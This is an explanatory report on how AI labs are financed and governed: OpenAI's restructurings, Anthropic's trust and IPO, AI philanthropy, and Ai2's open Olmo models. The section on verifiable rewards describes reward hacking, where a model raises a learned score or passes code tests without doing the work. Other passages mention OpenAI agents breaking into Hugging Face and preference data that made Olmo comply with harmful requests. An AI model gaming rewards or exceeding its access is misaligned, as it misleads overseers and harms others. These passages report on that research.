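The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried a related idea. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Bengio joined as scientific director in 2024, aims to put a checker between a powerful AI and the world. LawZero's checker would estimate the probability of harm, while ARIA's would require a mathematical proof that an action stays within agreed limits, given an explicit model of the surroundings. ARIA's approach is much better suited to a power grid or a factory, where engineers can write down the model, than to a mental-health chatbot.

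ARIA planned to put £18 million into a single new organisation for the programme's machine-learning research. It appears to have since dropped that plan and concentrated on the mathematical tools, which work with any developer's models. An agency that pays only for the tools does not need a training budget, but it relies on companies to supply the AI and accept the checks. LawZero has accepted the higher cost of training because it thinks the checker itself must be trained differently.

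## OpenAI: a nonprofit that took investors to pay for computing

Like LawZero, OpenAI in its early years needed more money than donors had given, but it turned to investors rather than governments. It began in December 2015 as a charity, and by May 2026 it was a company worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). It had reached the frontier of AI, but the charity had become a minority shareholder in the business that does the research.

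### The billion-dollar pledge

The founders wanted a charity that could pay researchers like a start-up. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by TechEmails, reproduces a May 2015 email from the court record in which Sam Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk. Under Altman's proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". But that November, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

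Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. In a March 2024 post about the dispute, OpenAI (2024) said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was about an eighth of the public pledge but more than Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise.

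Donations paid for a good research group, which had 55 staff and 600 GPUs in July 2017. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filings list $51 million in expenses for 2018. At that rate, all the donations it ever received would have lasted less than three years. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing people.

### What the founders thought they needed

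Musk later sued OpenAI, and OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing many of the founders' emails and messages. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, so it may have left out embarrassing ones. But they record what the founders believed about money at the time, and some are unflattering to OpenAI.

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, explained why small laboratories were about to fall behind. Until recently, researchers could not easily use many chips for one experiment. Google could run more experiments than a university, but not much bigger ones, so a university could still compete. Then engineers learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, so they could run one 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He thought a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

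A month later, he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million for hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially. He believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

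Donors could have paid for the 5,000 GPUs, but they were much less likely to pay for the exponential growth that followed. Ten billion dollars is about 74 times what the nonprofit raised in donations, and it was still too low an estimate of the cost of competing. Anthropic now spends almost that much on compute in a single quarter.

OpenAI's computing bill also depended on its goal. Sutskever's list of what OpenAI had to do began with having the best AI results every year. A laboratory that only wanted to study AI safety could have planned for a much smaller cluster, though it would have had to work without the largest models.

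The founders considered several ways to pay for computing. They discussed merging with a chip start-up and selling a cryptocurrency, though they dropped the cryptocurrency idea. Brockman sketched a path that ended in a government project and wrote "when: ??" beside it. In autumn 2017 they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company. He wanted more than half the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job. Brockman and Sutskever refused because they feared that one person could end up controlling AGI. Musk withheld funding during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

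Musk next proposed moving the group into Tesla, his car company, where it would have had an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the team did not want to work there. He left OpenAI in February 2018. Later that year, Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later, in December, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." When OpenAI changed its structure, it therefore still had enough money to operate but was about to lose any chance of matching Google.

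### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Investors and staff could make a profit, but only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything their stake earned beyond that. According to a 2022 message that OpenAI published, the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

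Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than seven times the total donors had given. Microsoft also became OpenAI's cloud supplier, so OpenAI paid much of the money back to Microsoft for computing.

The nonprofit kept legal control, but most of its activity moved into the company. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million, according to Fortune.

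The nonprofit's control was seriously tested in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to remove him, but the company's value lay in its staff and its access to computing, and the board had no power to keep either.

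### The 2025 exchange

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Investors' returns are no longer capped. In Delaware, where the company is incorporated, only shareholders with sizeable stakes can sue directors for getting that balance wrong. Directors can therefore put safety ahead of profit, but the structure puts little pressure on them to do so.

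The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal preserved Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but ended its exclusive right to supply cloud computing.

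A simple model indicates what the Foundation gained and lost. Let K be the most that investors and staff could ever have received under their caps, and V the total value the company eventually creates for its owners. Leaving out the warrant and the effect of new share issues, the nonprofit's portion would be

under the caps: V − K, or nothing if V is less than K

under the new structure: 0.26 × V

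The two are equal when V = K / 0.74, or about 1.35 times K. K is not public. If it were $1 trillion and OpenAI were worth $852 billion, the nonprofit would have nothing under the caps, compared with about $220 billion under the exchange. If OpenAI were worth $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have $2 trillion under the caps and $780 billion under the exchange. So the Foundation does better from the exchange if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI builds something that transforms the economy. The founders had designed the cap for that second outcome, so that the benefits of AGI could still go to everyone.

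On paper, the Foundation has strong powers. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its safety and security committee oversees safety across the organisation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, also gave the nonprofit a veto over new model releases.

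The weakness is that the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. The Foundation began with eight directors, including Altman, and all except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The attorneys general may be a stronger safeguard because they have no stake in the company. But a critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that if the agreement got in the way of a share offering, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to change it.

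### Did OpenAI have a choice?

OpenAI's defenders argue that outside capital was the only way to reach the frontier, and the sums involved support them. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about 37 times all the donations it had ever received. In January 2018, Brockman reported that the wealthy people he had spoken to had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Musk, who later accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, had himself insisted that it needed billions a year, and he created a for-profit company to raise money in September 2017.

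This evidence is weaker on whether OpenAI could have stayed a charity for longer. The founders never tested how much donors would give to a laboratory that had already proved itself, and they never pursued the government project. OpenAI had published its first two GPT language models by February 2019, before the capped-profit company existed, so donations had paid for the start of the research that made it famous. Donations probably could not have paid for GPT-4, but that model came four years later.

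Critics argue that the money gradually displaced the mission. Each change in structure loosened a limit on investors. The nonprofit went from running a laboratory to owning shares in one, and when its board used its greatest power in 2023, it lost. Some of the most telling evidence comes from the founders. In September 2017, before any outside investor had put in money, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial return within two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pushed harder on who would control AGI.

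That admission also complicates the critics' case, because it suggests that the influence of money began inside the nonprofit. Other changes that people often blame on investors also began there. While Musk was still involved, Sutskever told him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Before the Microsoft deal, OpenAI already wanted to have the best results every year, though investors later funded that goal and made it very hard to give up.

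No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors, and OpenAI denies ever promising to remain a nonprofit. Musk's lawsuit, which alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

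The available evidence suggests the founders were right that they needed investors to lead the field. They made a weaker case that a safety mission required leading it. Sutskever's argument about big experiments is one reason to think it does, since some dangers may appear only in the largest models. A nonprofit that accepts his argument must either raise billions or get access to someone else's model.

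### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company with a safety mission, so it never had to turn a charity into a business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the company's share-offering documents to calculate that it had raised $141 billion. That is about a thousand times what OpenAI raised in donations. Anthropic then sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

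Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. To keep investors from overriding that purpose, Anthropic uses special shares that separate voting power from financial stake.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Four of the five trustee seats were occupied when Anthropic filed, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining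 directors. Neither share pays anything. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which pay the same as ordinary shares but generally carry no vote.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share follows the split among public shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, and that it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date.

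| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | The Foundation elects all directors | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| Their financial stake | 26% at the 2025 restructuring | None for the trustees, about 10% for the founders |
| Overlap with management | The chief executive is a Foundation director | Founders run the company, trustees do not |

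Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's Foundation directors because they do not sit on the company's board or profit from its shares. But a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the original arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the company's lawyers in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Mowshowitz reads the 2026 terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trustees make a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

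Outside shareholders therefore have little power to push Anthropic away from its mission, but its need for money still could. The company has to keep attracting customers and paying for computing, and a trust that elects directors cannot change that. The trust has also not yet been tested in a dispute as severe as the one at OpenAI in 2023.

### Money returning to charities

The two companies' success has created very large charitable holdings, most of them still in shares.

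When the OpenAI Foundation received its stake, its chair announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to reduce AI's risks (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend $1 billion that year on life sciences and on protection against dangers such as biological threats (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026*, 2026). The $1 billion is less than 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring, which was $130 billion. Most private foundations in the United States must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion on a stake of that size.

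The grants the Foundation has announced through its People-First AI Fund are much smaller. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million for 208 community organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later. The Foundation committed a further $50 million for 2026 and took applications until 15 July, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities*. None of this money was for building AI models. The fund is only one of the Foundation's programmes, so these figures don't show whether the Foundation paid out the $1 billion.

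Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading. At that price, each founder's pledge is worth about $18.6 billion, and all seven pledges together are worth about $130 billion. The founders can give away everything they have pledged and keep their 50.1% of the vote, because the votes from the Class F share do not depend on how many ordinary shares they own.

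Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its stock in a Public Benefit Fund. These 846.8 million shares are worth about $82 billion at the same price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people. But the fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, so Anthropic decides what it pays for.

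The broadest forecast comes from Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that supports LawZero. He expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. The $40 billion covers giving by many donors to every cause, so Coefficient Giving would handle only part of it.

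### Whether it could pay for a frontier run

A final training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute. If the laboratory's share were in the same range, its research compute would cost $3.1 billion to $7.3 billion in total.

| Source | Amount | Research programmes it could fund |
|---|---|---|
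| OpenAI Foundation's plan for 2026 | $1 billion | A seventh to a third of one |
| OpenAI Foundation's initial commitment | $25 billion | 3 to 8 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $82 billion in shares | 11 to 26 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $130 billion in shares | 18 to 42 |
| Berger's forecast for all causes | $40 billion a year | 5 to 13 a year |

So charity could now pay for a frontier training run, which it couldn't when OpenAI changed its structure, but keeping up would be harder. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the same research programme would need $11 billion to $26 billion one year later. Anthropic already spends about as much on compute alone as all the new AI philanthropy Berger expects.

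Most of that philanthropy will also go to causes other than AI safety. If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would have $4 billion a year. One frontier project at the low end of the estimate would take more than three-quarters of that. Donors would have to prefer that project to a hundred grants of $31 million, each about as large as LawZero's starting budget. They might also worry that another frontier laboratory would add to the race they were trying to make safer.

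The value of the shares is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares traded between about $95 and $115 on their first day, which changed the value of the founders' pledges by more than $25 billion. Selling a large block would lower the price.

### Independence from the donors' companies

A group funded by shares in AI companies has a reason to go easy on those companies even if no donor asks it to. If a nonprofit published a serious flaw in Anthropic's models and the shares fell 10%, the founders' pledged shares would lose $13 billion in value, more than any safety group has ever received. A nonprofit that depended on that money would have reduced its own future income by publishing the flaw.

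Redwood Research is a real case of this kind of dependence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the companies' share prices. Here the money at least came through a separate grant-maker, and no evidence has emerged that it affected the investigation. But Stan is concerned about the next round of funding, which Berger expects to come from the listings.

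The link's one advantage is that charities will have the most to spend when AI companies are growing fastest, which is probably when safety work matters most. That advantage disappears in a crash or a scandal, when outside investigators may be needed but their donors have just lost money.

The conflict also depends on what the nonprofit builds. A successful guardrail that Anthropic or OpenAI can use may raise the value of the donors' shares, while a successful safer assistant that takes those companies' customers lowers it. A safety-first system meant to compete with the companies is therefore the project their shareholders have most reason not to fund. Mozilla has had a similar conflict for years, because its browser competes with that of Google, its main source of income.

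The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it oversees OpenAI's safety and its wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. A grantee that criticised the company would be criticising most of its funder's board. Coefficient Giving is further removed, since it can draw on several donors and choose its own grantees.

Donors can weaken the link by selling their shares first and giving cash, preferably for several years at once. A charity that receives shares can also sell them itself, and it loses almost no influence over Anthropic by doing so because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. An endowment invested in other assets would be the most independent arrangement, but at a 4% annual payout, a laboratory would need about $78 billion to fund even the cheapest research programme in the table, and rising costs would soon exceed the income. An endowment of $1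 billion would yield $40 million a year, enough for a group like LawZero to pay its researchers indefinitely while it looked elsewhere for compute.

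## The Allen Institute for AI: open models on philanthropic money

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, has relied on the wealth of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen since he started it in 2014, so it never had to bring in investors as OpenAI did. Allen's company Vulcan funded it at first, and his estate later took over. Its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, as GeekWire reported. Ai2 had about 200 staff in March 2026.

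If the fund paid out 4% of its assets a year, it would provide $124 million for AI, bioscience and environmental work combined. A training run the size of Grok 4's costs more than five times that. Ai2 could not compete at that scale, so it has tried to influence the field by publishing everything that goes into its models. Its mission puts openness ahead of safety, but safety researchers outside Ai2 use its models because they can see how they were made.

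### A model with its training record

Companies that release open-weight models usually keep the training data private. Ai2's Olmo language models are fully open, meaning anyone can download their parameters, training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A researcher who notices something odd in the finished model can go back through the checkpoints to see when it appeared and search the data for the cause.

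Ai2 built the first version of OLMo partly on LUMI, a public supercomputer. *OLMo* (2024) credits the chipmaker AMD and the Finnish computing centre CSC for access to LUMI, and the start-up MosaicML for code that Ai2 adapted. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation, which had up to 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

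### The $2.75 million run

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a training run. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | What Ai2 ran | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, on 512 chips and then on 1,024 | 44.5 |
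| Midtraining | Two parallel runs on 100 billion tokens each, richer in maths, code and questions with answers, which Ai2 then merged | 1.5 |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens, so that the model can handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens | 1 |
| Post-training | Example answers, preferences and reinforcement learning | 9 |

The accounts also make it possible to check the rule for estimating training compute. For 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 730,000 GPU-hours at the rate in the first worked example. Ai2 used about 980,000, a third more. Its chips reached 41% of their theoretical peak while they were running, slightly better than the example assumes, so most of the difference came from crashes, restarts and other interruptions. In post-training, Ai2 also lost at least one of the roughly five days of final reinforcement learning to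 instability.

The run used about 1/470 as much compute as Grok 4's, but that was not unusually little for a model of its kind. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which is only about 1.5 times as much as this run used.

A laboratory of Ai2's size can afford the $2.75 million training run, but a standing team that can build the model costs more. The $2.75 million excludes salaries and the research behind the training recipe, which the team developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied quickly to the large one. Ai2's advert for a postdoctoral researcher, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, offers $159,650 a year, less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists. If Ai2's 200 staff earned $159,650 on average, they would cost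 $32 million a year, nearly 12 times the price of the training run.

### Scores at release, and a year later

Ai2 compared its best version, Olmo 3.1 Think, with open-weight models of similar size. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | Gemma 3 27B (Google) | DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 87.4 | 92.6 |
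| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 79.5 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 61.8 |

Olmo beat Qwen 3 on seven of the 16 tests that Ai2 reported and lost on the other nine, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It did best at mathematics and at following instructions, where reinforcement learning helps most, and worst at science questions that require a lot of knowledge.

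These results make Olmo look somewhat better than it is. They come from a December 2025 update, for which Ai2 ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. That would have cost about $226,000 at the same price. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* launch page, the extra training added more than 20 points on IFBench and more than 5 on AIME. Ai2 also ran the tests itself and had used many of them to guide development. It held back four benchmarks until the end to check the base model. Olmo trailed Qwen 2.5 32B, an older Alibaba model, on all four. It beat Gemma 3 on two of them and trailed it on the other two.

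A year on, Olmo 3 is well behind the best open-weight models. Its GPQA score was already lower than the 71.5% that the full DeepSeek-R1 had reached in January 2025, and companies have since released several generations of stronger open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as all appearing between February and August 2026. These models are far larger than Olmo 3, so the comparison is little evidence of Ai2's skill. But Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training until he left Ai2 in 2026, concedes that the Olmo models were far from the frontier even for their size.

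### $152 million from the government and Nvidia

In August 2025, Ai2 (2025) announced an award that would pay for more computing than its founder's money had. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years to a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The project is meant to build fully open models for scientists in fields such as materials, biology and energy. Researchers at the universities of Washington, Hawai'i at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico are also working on it. Supermicro supplies the machines, and Cirrascale runs them.

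Nvidia's gift also serves its business, since everyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it. Nvidia publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, along with much of their training data. Ai2 depends on a donor that is both its hardware supplier and, in a small way, a rival. An NSF grant of similar size makes Ai2's position safer than if it relied on Nvidia alone.

The cluster, outside Austin, Texas, started work in May 2026 and uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes it as suitable for both large-scale training and experiments. In November, Ai2 released a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 5.27 trillion tokens in about a week on 128 B300 chips, so each chip did about 1.1 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, the same 128 chips could repeat Olmo 3's pretraining in about three months. Ai2 has the equipment to build more models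 of Olmo 3's size, and probably some several times larger.

The Allen Institute does not have the computing equipment to train models that approach the frontier. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $152 million on compute in less than a day and a half.

Ai2 argues that a GPU-hour does more good when everyone can use the results. It estimates that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work and 18% into the final model. Final runs also took a small share of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies normally keep their exploratory work private, but if Ai2 publishes its own, other laboratories can avoid repeating the experiments. Applied to Olmo 3, the estimate would imply a total cost of about $15 million, including some $12.5 million for exploratory work.

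That figure measures cost, though, and the value of the published work depends on who would otherwise have repeated it. A university group training a 7-billion-parameter model could skip most of the exploration. A company training a model hundreds of times larger has to check whether the lessons still hold at its own scale, and many may not. The largest savings therefore go to groups with about as little money as Ai2.

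### The departures of 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since 2023, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether charitable money was best spent on trying to keep pace. He and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, so the talks began only weeks after the $152 million award and before Olmo 3 came out.

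People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was also replacing the institute's overall annual budget with grants for individual proposals. They said the fund would probably favour practical applications of AI over open foundation models. The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy. Ai2's 2026 programmes already had full funding.

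Proposal-based funding is awkward for a laboratory that trains large models, because the team has to stay together between models and schedules slip. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025 but finished it in November. A funder who judges one proposal at a time can more easily see the benefit of a tool for doctors or conservationists than of keeping 30 engineers ready for the next training run.

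The fund still has a reasonable case. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other companies give away more capable models than Ai2 can build, so scientists who only need a good model already have one. Charitable money may achieve more in applications that companies neglect. But those companies do not publish their training data, so researchers cannot trace a model's behaviour back to that data. Applied work can also depend on Ai2's open models. For example, the postdoctoral researcher in Ai2's advert would adapt a model such as Olmo to study brain cells in Alzheimer's disease.

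Microsoft hired Farhadi within two weeks of the announcement, along with Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft. They joined Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own advanced models. Six of the ten were among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3, and two more, Farhadi and Hajishirzi, were senior authors. Lambert, another core contributor, left Ai2 separately.

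Ai2 had published its data and code, so its training recipe remained available after people left. But they took with them the experience of running it, such as knowing which warning signs matter when a training run goes wrong. Microsoft gained a team that charity and public money had helped train. The team seems unlikely to keep Ai2's habits of openness, since it is working on proprietary models.

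### What Ai2 still builds

Ai2 called the losses "a small number of departures" and said its mission was unchanged. Its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, promised longer-term research, open models and applied work in science, robotics and the environment. Noah Smith, who leads the OMAI project, stayed. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, came back to lead Olmo research and named "scaled pretraining" among the plans.

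The models Ai2 has released since then are small. In the week of 30 November 2026 it announced four releases, including agents for research and web browsing and a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text. The first was Olmicro, a set of five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents a research agent with 4 billion parameters, trained entirely in simulated search environments. Before the departures, in December 2025, Ai2 had released Molmo 2, which analyzes video and has a version with 8 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026, has a more efficient architecture that in some cases needs only half as much training data.

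Olmicro is useful because it is small. It updates the idea behind Pythia, a 2023 set of research models, and comes with 1,707 checkpoints. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight B300 chips, which would cost less than $800 at $4 per GPU-hour. Pretraining the largest would cost about $86,000. The largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's benchmarks, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, a slightly larger model that trained on more than twice as many tokens. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. A university department could therefore test a training idea on the smaller models and have some basis for predicting the result on the largest.

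New outside money has gone to applications. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of Google's weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2's job advert for a *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* describes plans for an open robotics framework in 2027.

Ai2 still trains models from scratch, but it appears to have released none larger than Olmo 3 in the year since. It has the chips to build a larger one and says it intends to, but it is doubtful whether it has the staff and whether its funder will be patient enough.

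### Rewards that a program can check

Ai2's best-known contribution to training methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Suppose a model gets the question "Pens cost $3 each, and the shop takes $5 off any order over $40. What do 18 pens cost?" The model writes eight solutions. A short program checks only the final answer of each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is 49 and 0 otherwise.

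In one common version of the method, the software then compares each reward with the group's average. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes the words in the right solutions more likely and the words in the wrong ones less likely. Over many thousands of questions, the model learns habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking its work, without anyone specifying them. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need questions that the model solves only some of the time.

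The older approach rewards a model with the score from a second neural network, which developers train to imitate people's preferences. A model can learn to raise that score without giving better answers. This is much harder when a program checks the model's answer against the correct one. The program can still reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, and a model that writes software can earn the reward with code that passes the tests and does nothing else. The method also needs a task with a checkable answer, which rules out most questions about whether an action is wise or kind.

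Ai2 named the method in its paper on Tülu 3, a November 2024 post-training project that tried to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3. The name caught on, but the idea was already in use. Programmers had long scored code by running tests on it, and OpenAI had released o1 in September 2024 after finding that its scores on competition mathematics rose with the amount of reinforcement learning. When Lambert announced Tülu 3, he mentioned o1 and an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model as existing examples of new ways to train. DeepSeek-R1, which relied heavily on large-scale reinforcement learning, came out only two months after Tülu 3. Because the gap was so short and DeepSeek's early version was already public, DeepSeek was almost certainly working in parallel.

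In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, Lambert admits that the institute reacted too slowly to reasoning models even though it had been doing similar work. Ai2 had the idea, a name for it and a public recipe, but companies with more computing power got most of the benefit. Ai2 applied the method to its own reasoning model a year later, in Olmo 3.

Ai2's full openness also helps outside researchers run more reliable experiments on RLVR. Most such experiments start from open-weight models whose pretraining data is secret. If that data included the test questions, RLVR may only prompt the model to recall the answers, and experimenters have found that meaningless rewards can then seem to work as well as true ones. Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 for these experiments, with training questions they had checked for overlap with the pretraining data. Researchers who use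 it can be more confident that an improvement comes from the rewards.

### Tracing a safety failure to its training data

In 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies what happens inside neural networks, used Olmo to find out why post-training sometimes makes a model less safe. Goodfire looked at preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Ai2's dataset for this stage, Dolci, has hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read and work out their combined effect on the model.

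Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in Dolci in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. In September, Ai2 described how the researchers then changed the data and measured whether the model became safer without losing its other gains.

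Goodfire's method can also predict changes in behaviour before a full training run, including changes that nobody has thought to test for. One prediction concerned fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write it. The example is silly, but a dangerous behaviour could be just as specific and as easily missed by existing tests.

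This is a more practical contribution to safety than most of Ai2's benchmark scores. The flaw was in Ai2's data, and an outside company found it because Ai2 had published the data. Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen said they did not have to guess which part of the pipeline had caused an effect, because they could change one part and compare the result with the official checkpoints. With a closed model, or even an open-weight one, they could have seen the harmful answers but not the pairs that encouraged them.

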